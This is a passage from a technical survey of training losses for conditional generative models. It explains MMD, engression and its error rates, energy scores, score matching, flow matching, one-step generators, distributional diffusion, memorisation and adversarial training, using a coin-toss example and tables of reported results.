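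Many developers use a Gaussian kernel, exp(−|u − v|²/(2h²)), with a chosen width h. In the running example with h = 1, the squared MMD between the constant 0 and the fair coin is 0.35. With h = 10, it is only 0.000075, while shifting the correct coin toss by ½ gives a squared MMD of 0.0025, over 30 times as much. A kernel much wider than the data therefore behaves almost like exponent 2, and the squared MMD depends on little besides the difference in means. With a very narrow kernel, a draw far from every outcome receives almost no gradient.

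Chatterjee, Choudhury and Hore (2025), in *One-shot Conditional Sampling*, train a conditional generator with MMD and only one noise draw per record. They pair each record with others that have similar inputs, and compare the outcomes and draws within each pair. They prove that the generator's distribution converges to the true one as data accumulate. But draws from neighbouring inputs can differ because the inputs do, so the method needs neighbours close enough that their conditional distributions are nearly the same. Taking two draws at the same input avoids this problem but requires a second pass through the network.

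### Engression

Shen and Meinshausen (2023) turned the energy loss into a general regression method in *Engression*. They prove that if some network in the chosen class has the right conditional distribution, any minimiser of the expected loss has it too, at almost every input in the range of the data. This also holds for vector outcomes. For a single number, Yang and colleagues identify the minimiser with the inverse of the conditional cumulative distribution function, the same quantile construction used to prove the noise-outsourcing lemma. Other functions of the noise that give the same conditional distribution minimise the loss equally well.

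Users who want the mean can average many draws. In the software's example, a linear model with 1,000 records and five inputs, the averages had a squared error of 1.045 on slightly shifted test data. This is close to the lowest achievable error, because the noise in the outcomes has variance 1. Shen and Meinshausen also tried MMD and the KL divergence as training losses and got comparable results. They prefer the energy loss because it has no kernel width to tune and needs no adversarial training.

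Their main interest is extrapolation, predicting at inputs beyond the range of the training data. The spread that squared loss averages away can help with this. Suppose Y = g(X + η), where g is an increasing function, the training inputs go up to 1 and the noise η lies between −½ and +½. The largest outcomes near X = 1 are then close to g(1.5), so the data contain information about g beyond the last input. A regression on the mean averages these outcomes with the rest. If the noise is added after g, as in Y = g(X) + η, the outcomes contain no such information.

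Shen and Meinshausen tested this on air-quality measurements, predicting nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbons. They trained on the quarter of the records with the lowest hydrocarbon levels, using networks of three to nine layers and ten random starts for each depth. Within the training range, engression and squared-loss regression fitted about equally well. Beyond it, engression stayed accurate for some distance and then drifted moderately, while the predictions of the squared-loss networks, especially the deeper ones, varied widely between random starts. The advantage depends on where the noise enters, and in the quadratic models they analyse, engression extrapolates as a straight line when the noise comes after g.

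### How fast the error falls

The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a perfect minimiser. Several analyses from 2026 study what happens with only n records. *Error Analysis of Neural-Network-Based Engression* (Chen, Guo and Shen, 2026) splits the excess loss into three parts. Approximation error arises because the network cannot represent the true generator exactly. Stochastic error arises because the records are a finite sample. Monte Carlo error arises because training uses m noise draws per record instead of the full average over the noise.

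Their bound on the Monte Carlo error shrinks with n at the same rate as their bound on the stochastic error and, apart from constants, is smaller by a factor of √m, so two draws are enough to achieve the overall rate. Chen and colleagues also warn that using few draws makes the loss surface noisy, which can slow gradient descent.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the excess loss falls at least as fast as

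n^(−β/(2β + t)),

where β measures the smoothness of the true generator, roughly the number of derivatives it has, and t is the number of variables it depends on, noise included. If the generator is a chain of simpler functions, the hardest link sets the rate, and t counts only the variables that enter that link. With β = 2, three inputs and one noise number, the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many records.

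In *Theoretical Analysis of Engression and Reverse Markov Engression*, Huang, Xu and Zhu (2026) derive a bound of the same order. They also analyse a version that builds each sample in several steps and show how errors pass from one step to the next.

Tan, Li and Xue (2026), in *Belted Engression*, prove that more draws improve the rate, up to a limit of n^(−β/(β + t)). In the same example, the limit is n^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes 8 times as many records instead of 16. To reach this limit, m has to grow in proportion to the cube root of n, which means about 100 draws per record for a million records.

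They also insert a narrow layer that compresses X to a few numbers before the noise enters. Suppose the outcome depends on 100 inputs only through two very smooth summaries, with β = 2 and one noise number. With enough draws, the bound improves from n^(−2/103), which barely shrinks as n grows, to n^(−2/5).

Chai and colleagues obtained a faster rate for single-number outcomes, but they assume that the conditional distribution function has no jumps. Chen and colleagues point out that this excludes outcomes such as g(X) plus 0 or 1 with equal chance, the coin toss with a moving centre. Their theorem covers this case if the noise input is also a coin toss. With continuous noise, the generator would have to jump between the two outcomes, which would violate the smoothness assumption.

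All these bounds describe the network with the lowest training loss in a class of limited size, and training may not reach that network. Without the size limit, a network could memorise the outcomes, as with any other loss.

### Adding up scores over coordinates

CRPS applies to one number at a time. For an outcome with many components, a common choice is to compute it for each component and add the results, as many weather models do over grid points. Each score depends only on the distribution of its own component, so the sum does not depend on how the components vary together.

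Suppose Y consists of two numbers that always agree, either both +1 or both −1, with equal chance. The joint energy loss uses the distance between whole vectors and can tell the following generators apart:

| Generator | Sum of the two CRPS values | Joint energy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers always agree | 1 | 0.71 |
| The numbers are independent | 1 | 0.85 |
| The numbers always disagree | 1 | 1.29 |
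| Always (0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 |

The summed CRPS prevents collapse, because a constant output has twice the loss of a correct spread in each number. But it gives the same score to a generator whose outputs are all correct and one whose outputs are all impossible. The network's structure and starting weights therefore determine how the numbers depend on each other. For this reason, Schillinger and colleagues use the joint score over all locations and climate variables. They first transform each variable at each location to a normal distribution, because otherwise the variables with the largest numerical values would dominate the distance.

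### Weak signals in high dimension

The joint score is strictly proper in any number of dimensions, but getting the dependence right can improve it very little. In the table, the generator with two independent numbers closes 79% of the gap between collapse and the truth. With ten numbers that always agree, an independent generator still closes 61% of the gap, although only two of its 1,024 possible outputs occur in the data.

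Weaker dependence is much harder to detect. Take 10,000 standard normal numbers that come in 5,000 pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair and none between pairs. A generator that gets every number right separately but makes them all independent has an energy loss of about 71. Distances between random points in so many dimensions are nearly constant, and the correlations change their averages only slightly. For d numbers with pair correlation r, the excess loss is approximately

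r² / (8√(2d)),

which is 0.0007 here, or a thousandth of one per cent of the loss. The two-sample estimate for a single record has a standard deviation of about 0.9, so even an average over a million records has a sampling error as large as the effect. The log loss of the same generator is about 4,150 nats above the minimum, or 0.83 for each pair, which a single record would usually reveal.

Errors in the total spread are still easy to detect, because a generator that always returns the mean has a loss of 100 instead of 71. A large model can therefore learn the right amount of variation long before it learns the right patterns.

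The loss can also give only a small penalty to a wrong distribution in one dimension. In the running example, the best generator of the form uZ, with normal noise Z, has a loss of 0.595, much closer to the true distribution's 0.5 than to the collapsed generator's 1. Yet its samples form a single broad hump centred on 0, a value that never occurs in the data.

One remedy is to generate a large outcome in smaller parts. EnScale first produces the large-scale weather pattern on an 8-by-8 grid (256 numbers for four variables), then doubles the resolution four times. Each stage has its own generator and energy loss. Another option is to generate the parts autoregressively and apply the energy loss to one part at a time.

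### Images and text in one step per token

EAR applies the autoregressive method to images, representing each image as a set of continuous vectors, or tokens. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes the tokens generated so far. A small network takes the transformer's output and 64 random numbers and returns the next token in one pass. This small network holds about 15% of the parameters, and Shao and colleagues train it with the two-sample loss at exponent 1.

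The largest EAR model, with 937 million parameters, scored a Fréchet Inception distance (FID) of 1.97 on 256-by-256-pixel images. FID compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better. MAR, a model of nearly the same size and design whose head generates each token by diffusion in many small steps, scored 1.55. But EAR takes about a second per image, while MAR needs nearly ten times as long for images of comparable quality.

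Shao and colleagues also trained a transformer with squared loss and added Gaussian noise to its outputs at sampling time. With a well-chosen noise level, the images were passable but far worse than EAR's.

The exponent had the effect the theory predicts. After 400 passes through the data, the smallest model had an FID of 3.55 at exponent 1, 4.32 at 1.75 and 188.1 at 2, where its pictures were meaningless.

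The score is also strictly proper for exponents α below 1, but training with them collapsed. The gradient of the spread term is proportional to the distance between the two draws raised to the power α − 1. When α is below 1, this gradient grows without limit as the draws approach each other, and at the start of training they are nearly identical. Even at α = 1, the model failed to converge until the researchers cut the head's learning rate to a quarter of the transformer's.

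*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to text with a system called CALM. An autoencoder compresses four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers, from which it can recover more than 99.9% of the tokens. The language model then predicts the next vector instead of the next token, so it needs a quarter as many steps.

Because CALM has no computable likelihood, its developers evaluate it with a Brier score estimated from samples. They draw two continuations, x₁ and x₂, and compare them with the real text y:

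1[x₁ = y] + 1[x₂ = y] − 1[x₁ = x₂].

This score has the same structure as the two-sample energy loss, but it uses exact matches instead of distances, and higher is better. BrierLM combines such scores for stretches of one to four tokens into a summary measure on a scale from 0 to 100. On ordinary language models, where both BrierLM and the usual cross-entropy loss can be computed, the two have a correlation of −0.97.

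The exponent affected text in much the same way as images:

| Exponent | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrierLM | training failed | 4.70 | 4.42 | 4.46 | 4.30 | 0 |

The standard set-up uses eight draws per step. Two draws gave a score of 4.37 with 82% of the standard training compute, and twelve gave 4.72 with 113%. Two draws are enough to learn from, consistent with the theory, but eight give a less noisy gradient, which justified the extra compute.

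A CALM model with 371 million parameters scored 5.72, slightly below the 6.05 of an ordinary transformer with 281 million, but took 44% less computation to train and 34% less to run. The saving comes from compressing several tokens into each vector. When each vector stood for a single token, CALM needed more computation than an ordinary transformer and performed worse.

The CALM paper also compared the energy head with two multi-step heads on the same transformer. The diffusion head, sampling in 100 steps, was clearly the worst. The flow-matching head learned faster at first and came close to its best quality with four steps, but the energy head reached the highest final quality with one. This reverses the order found for images, where the diffusion model scored better. The text comparison used small models and 50,000 training steps, a fifth of the full schedule, so it does not show which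 head would be best at full scale.

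## Score matching, diffusion and flow matching

Diffusion and flow-matching models usually use squared loss in training, yet they produce varied samples. The trained network still returns a conditional mean, but it receives a partly noised copy of the outcome along with X, so it averages only over the outcomes compatible with that copy. To generate a sample, a separate program called the sampler starts from pure noise and calls the network many times. Different starting noise leads to different outcomes.

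### The score function

The score function is the gradient of the log density with respect to the outcome:

s(y) = ∇ log p(y | x).

The score points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it is (μ − y)/σ². Multiplying a density by a constant doesn't change its score, so a network can learn the score without making the density add up to 1. A program can also sample using only the score, by starting at any point and repeatedly adding h times the score, for a small h, plus normal noise of variance 2h.

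To learn the score, one would like to minimise ½E[(s_θ(Y) − s(Y))²], where s_θ is the network's output, but nobody knows s(Y). In 2005 Hyvärinen found a way around this. When we expand the square, the unknown score appears in the cross product and in a constant that doesn't depend on the network. For a single number, s = p′/p, and integration by parts gives

E[s_θ(Y) s(Y)] = ∫ s_θ(y) p′(y) dy = −E[s_θ′(Y)],

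provided that s_θ·p vanishes at both ends. Minimising the original loss is therefore the same as minimising

E[½ s_θ(Y)² + s_θ′(Y)],

which needs only recorded outcomes. As a check, suppose that the outcomes have mean 0 and variance v and that the network has the form s_θ(y) = −ay. The objective is then ½a²v − a, which is lowest at a = 1/v, so the model learns the correct spread.

For vectors, s_θ′ in this objective becomes a sum of derivatives, one for each component, which takes a lot of computation for images. The objective also barely depends on the probabilities of isolated peaks. In the coin toss with added noise of standard deviation 0.1, changing the model's probabilities for the two peaks from ½ each to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the log loss by 0.51 nats. But it raises Hyvärinen's objective by less than 10⁻¹⁸, because the score changes only near 0, where outcomes almost never occur. Adding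 more noise to the data makes the peaks overlap and also leads to an objective that needs less computation.

### Tweedie's formula

Let W = αY + σZ be a noised outcome, where Z is standard normal and independent of the data. The density of W is

q(w) = E[N(w; αY, σ²)],

and its derivative is

q′(w) = E[((αY − w)/σ²) · N(w; αY, σ²)].

By Bayes' rule, dividing by q(w) turns the right-hand side into an average over the outcomes that could have produced w:

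∇ log q(w) = (α E[Y | W = w] − w) / σ².

Rearranging gives Tweedie's formula, which Yesiltepe, Berner and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Matching Distillation*, use in this form:

E[Y | W = w] = (w + σ² ∇ log q(w)) / α.

A network trained with squared loss to predict Y from W learns the left-hand side. Ordinary regression on noised data therefore gives the score of the noised distribution without the extra derivatives. This method is called denoising score matching, and *Diffusion Models for Causal Discovery via Topological Ordering* (2022) credits Vincent (2011) with the link between denoising and the score. *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the equivalence holds at every noise level. Diffusion models use many levels because the network learns how probable the different peaks are from heavily noised data and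 learns their detail from lightly noised data.

Many diffusion models predict the noise Z instead of Y. Since W is known, the conditional mean of either one determines that of the other, and the mean of Z given W is −σ times the score. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, write the common losses in one form whose target is a combination of Y and Z. They stress that many pairs of outcome and noise can produce the same noised point, so the network learns the average of their targets.

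### The coin toss, step by step

Flow matching connects noise and outcome by a straight line,

Y_t = (1 − t)Z + tY,

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the outcome). During training, the program picks a random t and computes Y_t from a recorded outcome. The network receives Y_t, t and X, and predicts Y or the velocity Y − Z.

In the running example, a state Y_t = y could have come from +1 or −1. The odds in favour of +1 are exp(2ty/(1 − t)²), so the best prediction under squared loss is

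m_t(y) = tanh(ty / (1 − t)²).

At t = 0, this is 0 for every y, because pure noise contains no information about the outcome. At t = ½ it is tanh(2y), and at t = 0.9 it is tanh(90y), which is close to +1 or −1 unless y is almost 0.

The sampler has no recorded outcome. It draws Z, treats it as the state at t = 0, and moves the state with the velocity

v_t(y) = (m_t(y) − y) / (1 − t).

Suppose Z is 0.5 and the sampler takes five steps of length 0.2:

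| t | State | Best prediction | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every prediction in the table is a conditional mean. The prediction at t = 0 would be useless as a sample, but the sampler moves only a fifth of the way towards it, so the state stays positive. At later times, a positive state makes +1 more likely than −1, so the predictions move the state towards +1. Starting from −0.5 reverses the signs and leads to −1, so the starting noise determines the outcome.

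Using more steps brings more samples close to a real outcome. One step always returns 0, and two steps return tanh(Z). With two steps, 14% of samples fall within 0.1 of a real outcome, rising to 67% with three and 96% with five.

The probabilities are also correct when the steps are small. If the coin lands on +1 nine times out of ten, starting values above −1.28 lead to +1, and 90% of draws from a standard normal exceed −1.28. Paths on a line cannot cross, so the exact flow is the quantile recipe from the noise-outsourcing lemma, with normal noise in place of uniform.

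### Why the mean velocity is enough

An earlier section described computing the noise input from the target, which leaves a developer with the problem of where to get such noise at sampling time. Flow matching solves this by starting at t = 0, where the distribution of the state is known. It then has to keep the distribution of the state correct at every later time. For any smooth function φ,

d/dt E[φ(Y_t)] = E[φ′(Y_t)(Y − Z)] = E[φ′(Y_t) v_t(Y_t)].

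The velocity Y − Z enters this equation linearly, so its mean given Y_t can replace it. The same linearity test shows when a mean is enough for other purposes. Under mild conditions, points that start as pure noise and move with the mean velocity have the same distribution as Y_t at every t, and so end with the distribution of Y. Wang and colleagues prove this for any input X. They also point out that the intermediate states supply no new observations about the true outcome. These states carry forward the sampler's partial selection of an outcome.

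Some diffusion samplers also add fresh noise at each step and use the score to correct for it. The outcome then depends on both the starting noise and the added noise.

The network normally receives t because the formula for m_t depends on it. Sun and colleagues removed this input and found that most models became only slightly worse. Some flow-based models improved, and one variant failed badly. A noisy image contains enough information to estimate its own noise level, to within about 1.3% for a 32-by-32 colour image by their approximation. The single number in the coin toss gives little information about the noise level.

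### The same network with one step and with many

Wang and colleagues ran the same trained networks with different numbers of steps. In their toy problem, the outcome is a point near one of eight centres on a circle of radius 2, and the input is a noisy clue about which centre it is. They did part of the training at t = 0 so that the network learned to predict from pure noise.

With a weak clue, a single step gave points inside the circle, on average about 1.6 from the nearest centre, compared with 0.19 for real outcomes. An ordinary regression network gave almost the same result. For a given clue, drawing new noise barely changed the single-step output (variance 0.002). With 15 steps, the same network produced points near the centres (variance 3.57, compared with 3.81 for exact samples). Many were near the wrong centre, because the clue did not identify the right one. With a better clue,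 89.6% of the samples were nearest to the right centre, the same share as with exact sampling.

Fifteen steps still left too little spread around each centre. With a fully reliable clue, the variance was 0.028 instead of 0.045. Replacing the network with the exact formula for the conditional mean gave 0.029, so the error came from the coarse steps, not training.

The researchers then turned to view synthesis, in which a network predicts how a scene looks from a new viewpoint. They converted an existing regression network, LVSM, into a flow model called JiT-LVSM and ran it for ten steps. PSNR is the squared error in decibels, with higher values better, while lower values of FID mean more realistic images:

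| Data set and source photos | PSNR, LVSM | PSNR, JiT-LVSM | FID, LVSM | FID, JiT-LVSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealEstate10K, sparse | 19.78 | 17.94 | 32.84 | 21.45 |
| DL3DV, sparse | 16.81 | 15.13 | 108.7 | 52.02 |
| RealEstate10K, rich | 27.14 | 27.77 | 2.979 | 2.977 |
| DL3DV, rich | 22.29 | 22.93 | 3.996 | 3.292 |

When the source photos contained little information about the new view, the flow model, JiT-LVSM, produced more realistic images than LVSM, but its PSNR was 1.7 to 1.8 dB lower, as the perception-distortion trade-off predicts. The gap would be about 3 dB if LVSM returned the exact conditional mean and JiT-LVSM sampled perfectly. When the source photos contained more information, JiT-LVSM was better on both realism and PSNR. No sampler can beat the exact conditional mean on squared error, so LVSM must not have returned that mean exactly.

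In depth estimation, most pixels have only one plausible answer. Wang and colleagues converted DUSt3R, the 3D reconstruction network mentioned earlier, into a flow model called JUSt3R. The table compares one step with ten steps of the same network. A veil error is a depth edge where the prediction falls in the middle of the gap between the two surfaces, and flying pixels are points that appear to float off a surface:

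| Data set | Relative depth error | Veil errors | Flying pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU-v2 | 0.070 → 0.071 | 21.9% → 18.6% | 3.7% → 2.3% |
| TUM | 0.165 → 0.178 | 23.1% → 16.9% | 3.8% → 2.2% |
| Bonn | 0.096 → 0.105 | 22.0% → 14.4% | 2.1% → 1.4% |
| Sintel | 0.400 → 0.402 | 18.8% → 18.5% | 3.0% → 1.7% |
| KITTI | 0.096 → 0.109 | not measured | 10.6% → 8.9% |

The extra steps reduced the errors at boundaries and slightly increased the average depth error. A model scores better on both boundary measures if it chooses a surface, even the wrong one. A separate measure of depth-edge placement improved on three of the four data sets where it could be computed and got worse on the fourth, Bonn. JUSt3R kept DUSt3R's training loss, which is based on distance rather than squared distance, so the proof that the flow ends at the correct distribution does not strictly apply.

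### One-step generators

Fifteen steps take about 15 times as much computation as one, so developers want to generate a sample in a single step. An ordinary flow model fails at this because its prediction at t = 0 is m(X) regardless of the noise, so a one-step generator needs a different training target.

Consistency models learn where each path ends. Because all the states on a path have the same endpoint, training makes the network's output at one state match its output at a slightly later state on that path, with the later output treated as a fixed target. At t = 1, the output has to equal the state. *Beyond Single Tokens* (Hoogeboom, Ruhe et al., 2026) describes this as a generator that uses itself as the target for part of the path. In the coin toss, the correct output is the sign of y at every t, including t = 0. Squared loss does no harm here because each starting value has only one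 endpoint, so there is nothing to average.

Mean-flow models learn the average velocity over the rest of the path. For the path from 0.5 to +1, the velocity at the start is −0.5, because the mean prediction is 0. But the average velocity over the whole path is +0.5. A single step with the starting velocity ends at 0, and a single step with the average velocity ends at +1. If u_t is the average velocity from t to 1, then

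u_t = v_t + (1 − t) · du_t/dt,

where the derivative follows the path. The training program computes the derivative from the network itself, holds the right-hand side fixed and uses it as the target for squared loss. It replaces the unknown v_t with Y − Z, which is harmless because the velocity again enters linearly.

Drifting models do without paths. In the method that Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, introduced, a generator turns noise into an output g in one pass. The training program then computes a drift for each output,

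V(g) = (weighted mean of real outcomes) − (weighted mean of generated outputs),

where each point has weight exp(−distance from g/τ), so nearby points count most. Squared loss moves g towards the target g + V(g), which the program holds fixed. Real outcomes attract the outputs, and the outputs repel each other. *Drifting Field Policy* (2026) describes the repulsion as a way to prevent mode collapse.

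Suppose a generator for the coin toss returns +a or −a with equal chance. For a between 0 and 1, the drift at +a is

V(a) = (1 − a) · tanh(a/τ).

This is positive, so the outputs move apart until they reach +1 and −1. But the drift is also zero at a = 0, so a fully collapsed generator would stay there, though even the slightest spread would start it moving. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) makes the general point that a generator can reach equilibrium without matching the data. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge this and give conditions under which near-zero drift implies an approximate match.

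They generated images from class labels, and each class has many real images. With only one recorded outcome per input, the formula above would fail. The weighted mean of a single real outcome is that outcome, however far away it is. Averaged over the two faces of the coin, the drift at +a would be −a·tanh(a/τ), which pulls the outputs back to 0. (Deng and colleagues also normalise the weights across the generated outputs, which changes this calculation.)

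On 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet images, their one-step generator reached an FID of 1.54 when producing compressed images and 1.61 when producing pixels directly. They computed the drift on features from pretrained image networks, because images that are close in feature space tend to have similar content.

### Matching averages instead of single draws

Distillation trains a fast model, the student, to imitate a slow one, the teacher. Yesiltepe and colleagues average several of the student's draws for the same noised state and compare that average with the teacher's mean prediction, so individual draws can differ without penalty. Comparing each draw with the teacher's prediction under squared loss would make the student's draws collapse to that mean.

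By itself, this would determine only the mean, as the energy loss does at exponent 2. The researchers therefore also compare weighted averages, giving each output y the weight exp(λy). A collapsed student that always returns 0 has a weighted average of 0 for every λ. For a fair coin, the weighted average is tanh(λ), or 0.76 for λ = 1, so the comparison detects the collapse. They prove that if the weighted averages agree for all small λ, the whole distributions agree.

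The teacher returns only means, but when the noise is Gaussian, a single call with a shifted input gives an exponentially weighted mean. On the flow-matching path, the coin's mean given the noisy input y is tanh(ty/(1 − t)²). Weighting the outcomes +1 and −1 by exp(λ) and exp(−λ) changes this mean to tanh(ty/(1 − t)² + λ), which is the teacher's output at y + λ(1 − t)²/t.

Yesiltepe and colleagues distilled the image generator SDXL into a four-step model, using four student draws for each noised state plus an adversarial loss. They generated eight images for each of 1,632 prompts and measured diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct images in a set. Their model scored 4.46, and the best of six other fast models scored 3.22. Their model's FID was 19.14, about the same as the 19.20 of DMD2, an earlier method with a Vendi score of 2.52. But DMD2 followed the prompts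 more closely on one standard test, GenEval, scoring 0.588 against 0.554.

A related problem affects masked diffusion models for text, which start with hidden tokens and predict the probabilities of each one separately. Suppose two hidden tokens always match and are equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the model fills in both at once, they differ half the time. Filling them in one at a time, as an autoregressive model does, solves this but takes more steps. Hoogeboom and colleagues train a student model whose predicted probabilities vary from run to run. It can learn to assign nearly all the probability to +1 for both tokens in one run and to −1 for both in another, so the tokens match even when it fills them in together.

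### Distributional diffusion

An ordinary sampler treats the predicted mean as the only possible outcome, which *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025) describes as replacing the conditional distribution with a single point. This approximation becomes exact as the steps get smaller, but it is poor when they are large. De Bortoli, Galashov and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Diffusion Models with Scoring Rules*, replace the mean with a sample.

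Their network receives the noised state and a second noise input, and they train it with the energy score. At each step, the sampler draws a new value for the second input, gets a possible outcome from the network and uses it to compute the next, less noisy state. In the coin toss, an ideal network would return +1 or −1 even at the first step. In a test with two separate clusters of points, the network's outputs for a given state had close to the true spread, while a network trained with squared loss gave outputs close to the mean.

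On images, the method did better than ordinary diffusion with few steps and worse with many. De Bortoli and colleagues suspect that errors in the sampled outcomes add up over many steps. Giving the spread term in the loss a weight below 1 improved the results with many steps, even though it makes the spread too small.

The second noise input slows training by a factor of 1.3 to 7 in their experiments, because the loss needs several outputs for each noised state. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (Martorella, Galashov and colleagues, 2026) reduces this slowdown by adding the second noise input only in the last few layers, so that all the outputs share the earlier computation. It also varies the loss along the path, so that the loss rewards spread most when the state is very noisy and many outcomes are possible, and becomes more like squared loss towards the end.

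Their comparison on ImageNet used networks of similar size:

| Method | Training cost | FID, 4 steps | FID, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 1 | 26.53 | 4.97 |
| Original distributional method | 4 | 43.68 | 10.04 |
| With second noise in the last layers only | 1.5 | 17.51 | 5.41 |
| With all improvements | 1.5 | 13.13 | 4.56 |

In this test, the original method was worse than flow matching even with four steps, so a suitable loss was not enough. Moving the second noise input helped most. A larger network with all the improvements reached an FID of 4.48 with four steps and 2.38 with 50. The drifting model's 1.54 with one step is still better, but training this larger network did not require a pretrained network to compare features. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) adapts the approach to weather, where the second noise input lets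 one noised state lead to several possible forecasts.

### When the exact minimum copies the training data

With finite data, the network that minimises the training loss exactly is not the one a developer wants. Suppose the training outcomes are y₁, …, yₙ and there is no input X. The best prediction on the training data is then a weighted average of them,

m_t(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−(y − t·yᵢ)² / (2(1 − t)²)).

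The tanh formula for the coin toss is this average with two training points, +1 and −1. The sampler turned noise into one of those two points, and with n training points it would turn noise into one of the n. This is correct for the coin, which has no other outcomes, but an image generator that did the same would only reproduce its training images.

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Memory and Overfitting Phenomena in Stochastic Interpolation Models*, Li, Lin and Yu (2026) prove that this happens for a broad family of flow and diffusion models. Under their assumptions, a deterministic sampler that takes small but finite steps of length h ends within a distance of order √h of a training example. Errors in the network's predictions allow samples to end further away, so a very low training error can be a sign of copying. They also trained models on subsets of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 ImageNet images,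 and the models trained on little data produced near-copies of their training images.

Conditional models can lose all variety in their samples. If each training input has only one recorded outcome, a model that minimises the loss exactly will return that outcome for that input, whatever the starting noise. As with any other loss, the network has to pool neighbouring inputs to produce varied samples.

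## Adversarial training and the effect of adding a reconstruction loss

Adversarial training compares distributions using a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish recorded outcomes from generated ones. The generator learns to produce outcomes that are harder to distinguish. The two networks form a generative adversarial network (GAN), called a conditional GAN when the generator also receives an input X. Like the energy score, this method needs only samples. Its optimum is the true conditional distribution, but training does not reliably reach it. For years, developers stabilized training by adding a reconstruction loss, which removed the variety from the generated outcomes.

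### The optimal discriminator

The discriminator D returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a pair (x, y) came from the data. Training adjusts D to maximise, and G to minimise,

E[log D(X, Y)] + E[log(1 − D(X, G(X, Z)))].

Let p(y | x) be the true density and q(y | x) the generator's. At each pair, the best D maximises p log D + q log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives

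D = p / (p + q),

which is ½ wherever the two densities agree. Substituting this into the objective leaves 2·JS(p, q) − log 4, averaged over X. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖r) + ½ KL(q‖r), with r = (p + q)/2.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q is zero only when they are equal, and reaches its maximum, log 2 (about 0.69), when they do not overlap. Many developers train the generator to minimise −log D instead of log(1 − D), which gives a stronger gradient when D is close to 0.

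Other losses for the discriminator lead to other divergences. Any convex function f with f(1) = 0 defines an f-divergence, the average of f(q/p) over the true distribution. For the KL divergence KL(q‖p), which Zhou and colleagues use, the second network maximises

E[D(X, G(X, Z))] − E[exp(D(X, Y) − 1)].

The optimal discriminator is 1 + log(q/p), and the maximum of the objective equals the divergence. *MCGAN* (Xiao, Ni and Yang, 2024) lists the optimal discriminators for several common losses. For the hinge loss, for example, it is +1 where p ≥ q and −1 elsewhere. In every case, the discriminator's output shows which outcomes the generator produces too rarely and which too often.

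These divergences give little guidance when the distributions do not overlap. If a generator for the coin toss returns +a or −a with equal chance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.69 and KL(q‖p) is infinite for every a between 0 and 1, and both are zero at a = 1. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, describe one remedy, which is to add the same kind of noise to real and generated samples so that their distributions overlap.

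### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance avoids the problem by measuring how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is the smallest possible average distance between Y and G over all ways of pairing them up. It also equals the largest value of

E[f(Y)] − E[f(G)]

over functions f whose value changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. A network called a critic approximates the best f, and developers limit its slope by restricting its weights or penalising its gradient.

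| Generator | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| +½ or −½ with equal chance | 0.69 | ½ |
| Always +1 | 0.22 | 1 |
| +1 nine times out of ten, otherwise −1 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| +1 or −1 with equal chance | 0 | 0 |

For outputs +a and −a, the best critic is f(y) = |y|, which gives a distance of 1 − a. Its slope pushes the outputs apart at a steady rate until they reach the real outcomes.

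### Why the discriminator needs the input

Suppose X is standard normal and Y is an independent fair coin toss with values +1 and −1. A generator that returns the sign of X produces both values equally often, so a discriminator that receives only the outcomes cannot distinguish it from the coin. But the generator always returns the same value for a given X. A discriminator that receives each outcome together with its X can detect this, because the generator never produces −1 when X is positive.

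The density of a pair (x, y) is p(x)·p(y | x) for the data and p(x)·q(y | x) for the generator. Since both share the factor p(x), the joint distributions match exactly when the conditional distributions match at almost every x. Zhou and colleagues base their method on this equivalence.

However, the discriminator should not receive the noise. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Flow Models* that training draws noise and real outcomes independently. In the coin toss, the real pairs (Z, Y) include every combination of signs, while a generator that returns the sign of Z produces only matching signs. A discriminator that received Z could therefore reject a correct generator's outputs, and training would oscillate or diverge.

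When the match is only approximate, the choice of distance matters. The KL divergence between the distributions of pairs equals the average KL divergence between the conditional distributions. *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching* (Chemseddine, Hagemann and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of pairs can be smaller than the conditional average. Suppose the true output is +1 or −1 with equal probability at every input, the inputs are 0.01 apart, and a generator alternates between +1 and −1 from one input to the next. The Wasserstein distance between the generated and true conditional distributions is then 1 at every input. The distance between the distributions of pairs is only 0.005, because half of the probability has to move to a neighbouring input and the rest can stay where it is.

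This can be fixed by forbidding movement between inputs, which means limiting the critic's slope in y but not in x. *Deep Bayesian Inversion* (2018) introduced the resulting loss for reconstructing images from indirect measurements. But with finite data, if each input has one recorded outcome y and the critic can change arbitrarily from one input to the next, the distance at that input is E|y − G|, the absolute error. As with other losses, the exact minimum is then a generator that always returns the recorded outcome.

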